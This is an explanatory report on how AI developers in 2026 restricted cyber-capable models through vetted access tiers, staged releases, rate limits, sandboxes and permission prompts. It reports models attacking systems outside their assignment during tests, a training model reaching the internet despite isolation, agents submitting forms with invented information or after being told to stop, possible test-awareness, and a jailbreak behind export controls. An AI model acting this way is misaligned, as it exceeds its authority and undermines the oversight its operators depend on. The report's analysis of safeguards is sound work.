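Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that by early summer the project was growing to roughly 200 partners. Anthropic admitted at the time that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A separate verification programme, with one level of access, already let security professionals apply for fewer interruptions on the company's weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

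On 6 October Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. All three include Mythos 5.1, a later model than Mythos Preview. A bug hunter with a personal subscription can now apply for access and should hear back within two days. In April Anthropic controlled who could use the model at all, while the new tiers mostly control which tasks it will do for each user.

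| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals, mostly on older models | No published cap |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing with GPT-5.6 Cyber and the newest general models; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | No published cap |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | No default cap |
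| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to review applications for Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Some requests, including those for extortion or the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

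The number of people admitted is known only roughly. In November, OpenAI still put its membership at "thousands" of professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic's last known figure, about 200 Glasswing partners, predates the new tiers. Those partners are organisations, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's count of individuals.

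Approval for security work doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for every member, and a biology model such as GPT-Rosalind needs its own access programme. For security work, the developer can check a document in which a network's owner authorises somebody to attack it. No owner can give that permission for the population a dangerous virus would infect, so a biology programme would probably have to depend on the applicant's laboratory and whoever supervises its safety.

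### What the restricted models add

A restricted model can offer more permission, more ability or both. OpenAI's August tests of GPT-5.6 Cyber separate the two fairly well. The company sent several models requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login, and counted how many each completed. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, and Sol with Daybreak Blue 2.0%. Removing the server-side screening for Blue made almost no difference to these requests because Sol's training still led it to refuse them. The test doesn't cover the ordinary defensive work that Blue is meant for.

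The difference in ability was much less consistent. GPT-5.6 Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on a test called ExploitGym. But Sol wrote better reports on flaws and did best on the harder ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. When OpenAI doubled the limit, the gap between the two models narrowed.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further security training, to selected Red customers. The table gives results from OpenAI's own tests, as reported in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости* and kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*.

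| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: exploit a given flaw in a remote target | 48.5% | 42.4% | 32.1% |
| Find flaws in web applications without their source code | 40.3% | 32% | Not reported |
| RemoteExploitBench: write exploits for known flaws in common applications | 95% | Refused every task (with Daybreak Blue) | Not reported |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor on ExploitGym. Astra, which didn't have the special training, scored 10.3 points higher than the same predecessor, so the training added about six points. Astra's 42.4% presumably comes from a version with reduced refusals, since the public version won't write exploits. Astra's refusals on RemoteExploitBench don't show whether it could have done the tasks.

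Outside tests also suggest that the general model has most of the hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from an earlier generation, solved 34. When the firm later tested GPT-6 Cyber, it found the model broadly comparable to Astra.

In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model tested without its public guardrails, had completed the institute's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the median cost at $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error had started the model further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any login credentials. The result is therefore weak evidence about the model's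 ability to break in from outside, but it does show that a model can be dangerous without special security training once its safeguards are off.

GPT-6 Cyber may have improved most at staying within its assignment. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack a service outside that assignment. The model went out of bounds in 0.07% of attempts without extra safety instructions, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. OpenAI still worries that models may recognise such tests and behave better during them.

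OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). NDTV reports that they also built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in comparable conditions. Without a matching figure for Astra, it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the special training.

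The trusted tiers mainly unlock abilities that the general model already has, so an attacker could get much the same result without joining one by getting past the public model's refusals. How much the identity check helps therefore depends on how strong the public model's safeguards are.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that only its staff will use the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that a small group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview earlier that month and still had it. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

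Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos model through an outside vendor. It had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The company doesn't seem to have announced its findings. Bloomberg's account is credible because Anthropic investigated it and didn't deny it, but the company has not publicly confirmed it.

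If the account is right, people outside a list of about 50 organisations gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model within weeks. Anthropic could still cut them off because it hosted the model. Its October rules address part of this weakness. They require members of the two higher tiers to use company accounts and devices that the organisation controls, and an outside testing firm to apply in its own name.

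### Defenders' complaints

Security professionals had complained about refusals for months before Daybreak's two tiers existed. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had high refusal rates, which blocked legitimate work as well as attacks. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

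By November the complaints were about Daybreak Blue. Some researchers told TechCrunch that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 without showing ID. But that model is weaker than Astra, so opening Astra to every Blue member could also give new abilities to any attacker who had passed the Blue checks.

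From 20 November, individual members could no longer use Blue through the API, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Their API keys still worked, but the usual refusals returned. They could keep using Blue through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or move to a business account. An independent researcher who had passed the identity check and built Blue into a personal scaffold therefore lost access to Blue in that scaffold.

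A planned change to data use caused more anger. OpenAI emailed members to say that from 29 November it would train its models on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had turned training off. It said this would also strengthen safeguards against misuse. But to join, individuals had been required to adopt a security setting that turned training off. The change did not affect business customers.

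The objection is stronger here than for ordinary chats because a security researcher's session may contain a client's code or an unfixed flaw. A model trained on that session might later help someone else find the flaw. According to Infobae, OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out such flaws, how long it would keep the material or whether people would read it.

A recent dispute in mathematics also made researchers uneasy. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had uploaded drafts on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, to Codex shortly before OpenAI presented a proof of its own. OpenAI denied having trained on their drafts.

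After the backlash, OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out. CyberScoop reported that in November OpenAI told customers they could keep Daybreak sessions out of training. This resolves the main objection if the opt-out works as promised, but the API restriction remains.

OpenAI has responded mostly by giving organisations more access. It opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Red customers on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy helps defenders who couldn't afford the service, but not independent researchers whom Red excludes.

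### Whether the checks exclude attackers

OpenAI publishes results from its open-source security project, including 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it has refused or how many members it has expelled. Outsiders can therefore see some of the benefit of trusted access, but they can't tell whether the checks work.

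A useful report would give the number of applicants in each tier and separate refusals for false identities or known links to attackers from refusals for missing evidence. It would also give the number of refused applicants who got in later, and how many of those turned out to be attackers. The total number of refusals wouldn't be enough, because most refused applicants may be honest people with incomplete paperwork, and Anthropic lets anyone reapply after seven days.

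For each expelled member, the companies could report how the account was misused, how long they took to notice, and whether the person had lied when applying, turned malicious later or had the account stolen. The remedy depends on the cause, since better identity checks would catch applicants who lie, while stronger logins would protect honest members' accounts from theft.

Even complete records would leave out attackers nobody noticed. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are attackers, and the checks stop 18. The other two get access to the model. If the company expels nobody that year, its record looks perfect whether those two did nothing or went undetected.

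Independent testers could fill this gap by submitting false applications with the developer's consent. They could use invented people, newly registered companies, or convincing but false evidence. Testers who got in would then make suspicious requests against systems built for the test. The share of applications accepted would show how well the identity checks work, and the time until testers were expelled would show how well the monitoring works. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same test so that outsiders could compare Blue with Defense Access. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to distillers suggest that ordinary sign-up would do badly on this test. The most useful result would be whether requiring a photo ID and a company registration does much better.

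## Staged rollouts and rate limits

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared people would use the model for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This became the standard example of a staged release. OpenAI couldn't take back a version after publishing it. In 2026 developers instead stage access to a hosted model by letting in more accounts, so they can also return to an earlier stage, as Anthropic had to do in June.

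### From restricted to general access

The table counts the days from the first access for selected customers to access for ordinary paying ones.

| Model (2026) | Restricted access | General access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 9 June, but offline from 12 June to 1 July | 0, then 19 offline |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, but offline from 12 to 26 June | None known | No general release |
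| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | July, exact date unconfirmed | About 7 to 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | From 4 September | 1 or 2, depending on the plan |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | None | Shelved |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | None | 17 November | 0 |

The date for Sol is an estimate based on Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, which puts its public release a little under two months before 3 September. "General" excludes people who don't pay. Free users never got Sol, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*, and Astra and Argon were also for paying customers.

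Google announced Argon on 30 September but limited it to testers, trusted partners and government work, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The early users belonged to Fairwind, Google's programme for governments and partners that need its strongest security models. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* dates their access to October, so the restricted stage may have lasted less than 13 days. Google used this stage to test its safeguards further, Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports. After the wide release, Google let only Fairwind members use a version with looser limits on security work.

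OpenAI's first stage for GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. The model went first to Daybreak customers (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and a day later to Business customers and those on the $100 and $200 Pro plans (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The $20 Plus plan followed from about 5 September. Paying customers still complained about the wait, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and offered to reset their usage allowances (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*).

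Outside customers can't find many problems in one day. If OpenAI made Astra safe enough to sell, it did so through earlier testing and by making the public version refuse to write exploits, a restriction that remained after the rollout.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Early in June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced AI models for national security risks, for up to 30 days before their public release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the order described developers' participation as voluntary and that the framework was still unfinished in late June.

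Anthropic launched two models on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Mythos 5 went only to the Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block its most dangerous abilities, was open to everyone.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities reliably, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig,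 in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

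Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

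Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its products back, but its factual claim has some outside support from Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. He also said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. That is hard to verify, and the government may have had evidence he hadn't seen. But if he and Anthropic are right about the flaws, the directive did almost nothing to limit attackers, because they could use another model.

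Some critics blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it. David Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. These remarks may explain why officials acted, but they aren't evidence that Fable was dangerous.

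On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer model. A short list of organisations is easier to vet than the whole public.

The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected broader availability within weeks. It objected to the government choosing the customers, not to staging the release. It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But it also warned of unforeseen risks when users combine the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

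Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The vetting was officially voluntary, but the request to OpenAI came two weeks after the government had in effect banned a competitor's models, so OpenAI probably didn't feel free to refuse.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. It said the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. That would have helped here, because the two sides had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn.

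### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The decision is notable because GPT-6 Astra had done well on a related test. According to OpenAI's own figures in *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, while Astra never did. Either the update behaved worse than its predecessor, or OpenAI noticed problems that the simulation had missed.

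OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and paying users and API customers got it the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI classed the new model as meeting its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level it had first assigned to GPT-6 Astra. It tightened the limits on risky security requests and strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions (CoinGape, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*). The company acknowledged that the limits might constrain some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*).

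OpenAI used a one-day restricted stage in September but none in November, for a model at the same risk level. It had also shown that it would cancel a release when a model failed its internal tests. Cancelling a release is a stronger limit than a short delay, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why it cancelled.

### How rate limits work

A staged rollout controls when an account gets a model, and a rate limit controls how much the account can use it. The developer's server counts requests and tokens, and rejects or delays further requests once the account reaches its limit. API limits usually apply per minute, while limits on subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus apply over several hours or a week.

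OpenAI sorts API customers into usage tiers, and customers move up as they spend more. For GPT-5.2, Tier 1 allowed 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Tier 5 allowed 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. Customers are limited by whichever cap they reach first. An agent that sends 50,000 tokens of code with each request would reach Tier 1's token cap after ten requests in a minute.

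Per-account rate limits slow down distillation (training another model on a model's outputs), unless the distiller spreads requests over many accounts. Eighty Tier 1 accounts together have the same token cap as one Tier 5 account. These limits therefore work only if the developer also makes accounts hard to get or notices when many are being used together.

The caps also leave room for mass automation. At 500 requests a minute, a Tier 1 customer could generate 720,000 short scam emails a day if the content classifiers let them through. Someone who wants a single working exploit, or one set of instructions for a poison, may never come near a cap, so refusals and classifiers have to stop those requests.

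### How the caps changed

In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly caps to its paid Claude plans, whose limits had until then reset every few hours. Some customers had been running its coding agent around the clock. The same month, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and limited Plus subscribers to 200 messages a week in its reasoning mode. After complaints, it raised the limit to 3,000 within days of the launch.

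Caps on the strongest models were tight again in 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly limit on it until 7 July and then needed usage credits. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gives OpenAI's estimates for Astra in September as wide ranges, because a long task uses more of the allowance than a short question.

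| ChatGPT plan | Local Astra messages per five hours | Weekly cap in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plus ($20 a month) | 5 to 45 | Not available in ordinary chat |
| Pro ($100) | 25 to 225 | 50, shared with an older model |
| Pro ($200) | 100 to 900 | 200 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 2025 figure of 3,000, because an agent may work for an hour on one message. In November, OpenAI claimed that the GPT-6.2 models needed fewer tokens for demanding tasks, so customers could get more done within the same limits (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

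Plus subscribers who use up their Astra allowance can buy more with credits, so the cap works as a price and won't stop a well-funded attacker. Altman's offer to reset allowances after the Astra rollout also suggests that OpenAI treats them as part of what customers buy. The per-minute API caps are firmer, though they too rise with spending. A subscriber who switches to a third-party agent through the API faces a per-minute cap instead of the five-hour one and has to pay for API use. The caps may well depend more on the supply of computing power than on the danger of misuse.

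### What a delay of weeks can do

Open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, going by the middle of most estimates, and Argon's 13 days are about a tenth of that. In two weeks, early customers can run a new model on their own code, fix the worst flaws it finds, and adjust their network monitoring software to recognize its attacks. But few software makers can get a fix onto most of their users' machines that quickly.

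The developer may gain more from a short delay than defenders do. It can see how a small group gets past the safeguards and fix them before millions of people try. The delay also keeps distillers from using the model for those two weeks, unless one is among the early customers.

Restrictions with no end date can give defenders more time, as they did in the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Google and OpenAI now combine a short delay with an open-ended restriction. They open the general model within days, but only vetted users get a version with fewer refusals.

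Developers could show that they used a restricted stage well by publishing what changed during it. For Argon, Google could list the jailbreaks that testers found between 30 September and 13 October and say which it fixed before the wide release. An outside tester such as AISI could attack the safeguards with the same methods at the start and end of the stage and compare the results. Developers could also announce beforehand what a model had to achieve before general release, so that outsiders could tell whether the date depended on the tests. The US government could likewise publish what it tested on Sol between 26 June and the July release, and whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

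## Sandboxes for code that models run

A sandbox can limit which files and networks a model's code reaches. Agents usually run the programs they write to test them, and a faulty or malicious program could delete files or send them to a stranger. Developers therefore run such code either in a container on their own servers or on the user's machine under restrictions that the operating system enforces.

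### Containers and local restrictions

A container is a closed-off workspace with its own files on a shared server. In the claude.ai chat app, Anthropic gives each session a new container, mainly to protect the company's own systems and keep customers apart. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't reach the files on the user's computer.

A coding agent on a laptop needs access to the user's files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's local sandbox, which restricts both file changes and network traffic. File isolation lets the agent change files only in its working folder. Network isolation sends all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved sites. Both restrictions also apply to any program the agent's commands start. Anthropic argues that both are needed, because without network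 isolation, code could leak the user's login keys, and without file isolation, it could bypass the network limits.

Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine runs on the user's desktop but can access little there beyond the folder the user has chosen. Anthropic used this stronger barrier because it didn't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command was safe.

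OpenAI and Anthropic also try to keep secrets such as passwords away from their coding agents. Codex cloud, which runs OpenAI's agent on the company's servers, lets its set-up phase use stored secrets, then removes them before the agent starts work. In Claude Code on the web, a proxy outside the container adds the user's login details only after checking what the agent is sending and where.

### What is open by default

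The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's documentation and, for the web version of Claude Code, an unofficial guide called Claude Almanac.

| Product | Where code runs | Files it can change by default | Network by default | What the user can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Code Interpreter | OpenAI's servers | Its temporary workspace | None at launch in 2023; current default unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
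| Codex cloud | OpenAI's servers | Those in its container | Off while the agent works | Chosen sites or the whole internet |
| Codex, local | User's machine | Project and temporary folders | Off | More folders, chosen sites, the whole internet, or no sandbox at all |
| Claude Code, local sandbox | User's machine | Working folder | Approved sites only; asks about new ones | More folders and sites |
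| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's servers | Those in its container | A standard list of approved sites | The whole internet; can also switch access off |

Codex starts with its sandbox on when it runs on a user's machine. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, users had to turn it on with a command, and otherwise relied on permission prompts. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the Windows version of Codex had no sandbox in September 2025, so its users could either approve nearly every command or let the agent run everything unchecked. OpenAI has since built a sandbox for Windows.

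The two local sandboxes also differ once a user allows network access. Claude Code prompts the user about each new site. Codex's basic network switch gives unrestricted internet access unless the user also turns on a separate filter, which is off by default, so a user in a hurry can allow far more access than the task requires.

Codex can also read many files outside the project, because programming tools need libraries stored elsewhere on the machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that these may include sensitive files, such as those holding API keys. The risk is smaller while network access is off, because code that reads a key can't upload it directly. Users can make particular files unreadable before turning on network access.

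Users can also start Codex with neither a sandbox nor approval prompts, though OpenAI advises against it and lets company administrators forbid it. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex in the sandbox and to get approval before it contacts an unfamiliar site. Customers can copy those settings only if they know about them.

### How the network opened up

When OpenAI brought Code Interpreter to ChatGPT in 2023, users could upload a spreadsheet and get back a chart, but the code couldn't fetch a web page. OpenAI also kept the Codex cloud agent offline when it launched in May 2025. Within weeks, the company let users turn on internet access but left it off by default.

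OpenAI also gave offline agents some of what they would otherwise get from the internet. The set-up phase in Codex cloud can download the libraries a project needs before the agent starts. The agent's web search normally uses OpenAI's stored index of web results, so it can look something up without opening a live page. This makes the agent less likely to encounter malicious instructions, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

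By December 2026, Codex cloud could operate a browser and a desktop inside its container and test an app much as a person would. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that customers could also connect it to private databases and give it temporary credentials. In three years, network access had gone from unavailable to optional, and agents could use it to reach a company's internal systems as well as public websites.

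### The cost of isolation

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". The user has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to add a mapping library to an app while the network is off, the download fails. The programmer then has to approve an exception or add the download site to the list of allowed sites, and has to do so again if the library needs map data from another site.

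Sandboxing is convenient mainly because users see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that it had reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it didn't publish how many people or what kinds of task the figure covered. Its engineers may also be better than most customers at setting up a sandbox. The figure doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced accidents, although fewer prompts may reduce approval fatigue, the tendency to click "approve" without reading.

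If a sandbox is set up incorrectly, code may still run without its protection. GitLab, a platform for software development, uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox for its own agents. If the sandbox can't start, GitLab by default runs the job without it and logs a warning. GitLab added an option to stop the job instead, but it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image. Claude Code also seems to continue when its sandbox can't start, unless an administrator changes a setting.

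Strong isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security team. The team's software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards but can't use them to watch the agent live. In an early version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the app was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's planning out of the machine but kept running the agent's code there.

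### The 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place during OpenAI's tests of hacking ability. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also attacked real systems during such tests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links all of their cases to testing by the security firm Irregular.

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training gained limited internet access despite the company's network isolation. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

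Anthropic disclosed another set of cases on 9 October, this time from evaluations outside cybersecurity. One Claude model ran commands on a university's server, and another submitted a police tip form containing invented information, which the recipients treated as spam. Some of the affected websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and knew of no customer data involved, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

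The total number of incidents is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, and it doesn't show how many of the incidents reached an outside system.

These incidents are poor evidence of how well customer sandboxes work. The hacking tests involved reduced safeguards or misconfigured environments, and the September model was still in training. In the October cases, the agents already had web access, so the problem was mostly how they used it.

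The October cases are still relevant to customers, who also give agents access to the web. One of the models involved was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to the public. In one test it submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step, and a sandbox that allows access to the site wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Anthropic says its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in testing. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block cases their designers hadn't seen.

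### Offline training, connected customers

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then required stronger sandboxes and redesigned its networks so that one compromised program wouldn't be enough to give a model internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

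After the September incident, OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without live internet access, and it announced the policy later that month. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company had built an "offline world" of stored web pages on which agents could practise browsing. OpenAI said that training and "most evaluation" didn't need the live internet, and that it would keep the restriction until better safeguards justified wider access. It didn't say what those safeguards would have to achieve.

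OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that frontier training environments have no live internet access. The company treats its staff's use of a model as a separate stage, in which the model can have wider access to the internet, Slack and internal code. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on live monitoring. Anthropic adopted a similar restriction in October, extending its limits on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable.

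Researchers thus went back to isolating models, while customers' agents stayed connected to the internet. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. A model in training may still be learning to cheat at its tasks, and stored pages can replace much of the web for it. Stored pages don't work for a customer who wants an agent to book a flight or test a live website. Developers have also finished training and testing a model by the time they release it.

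Stored pages can't reproduce everything a live website does, so a model that behaves well offline may meet some situations for the first time in internal use, or after a customer has connected it to a company database. As developers make training safer, they need more evidence from actual use.

### Missing evidence from customers

OpenAI reports that in December, the average active Codex thread in the cloud used 3.7 times as many tokens as a local one, up from 0.8 times in September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many customers give agents network access or turn off the sandbox, or how often a customer's agent accesses something it shouldn't.

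The four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November won't at first learn how often customers' settings fail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that the initial assessments focus on training and internal use. The evaluators may learn a good deal about how OpenAI contains its research models.

A lack of reported accidents would be weak evidence that the product sandboxes work. A user may not notice that an agent has read the wrong file, and Codex sends activity logs to a company's own monitoring system only if someone turns that on. Customers who build their own agents on the API may have no sandbox to report on, since OpenAI's *Sandbox security* leaves them to isolate the code and restrict its network access.

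The two companies could publish how many sessions ran with the default sandbox, with the network open, and with no sandbox, along with the confirmed out-of-bounds actions in each group. The groups wouldn't be directly comparable, because people may turn off the sandbox for harder jobs. Independent testers could correct for this by giving the released products the same tasks under each setting, using dummy accounts and websites built for the test.

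## Permission prompts and the people who answer them

Claude Code relied mainly on permission prompts rather than its sandbox until August 2026, when Anthropic began having a second model decide whether to approve actions by default. Users were approving almost every prompt, and in Anthropic's own tests the second model stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did.

### When a coding agent asks

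The scaffold usually compares each action the model proposes with a set of rules, then runs the action, refuses it or prompts the user for approval. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. OpenAI's Codex prompts less often because it runs most commands inside its sandbox and needs approval only to go outside it.

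In Claude Code's auto mode, an action classifier (the second model) answers in the user's place. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a particular command, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let almost any program run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working folder without review.
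3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.
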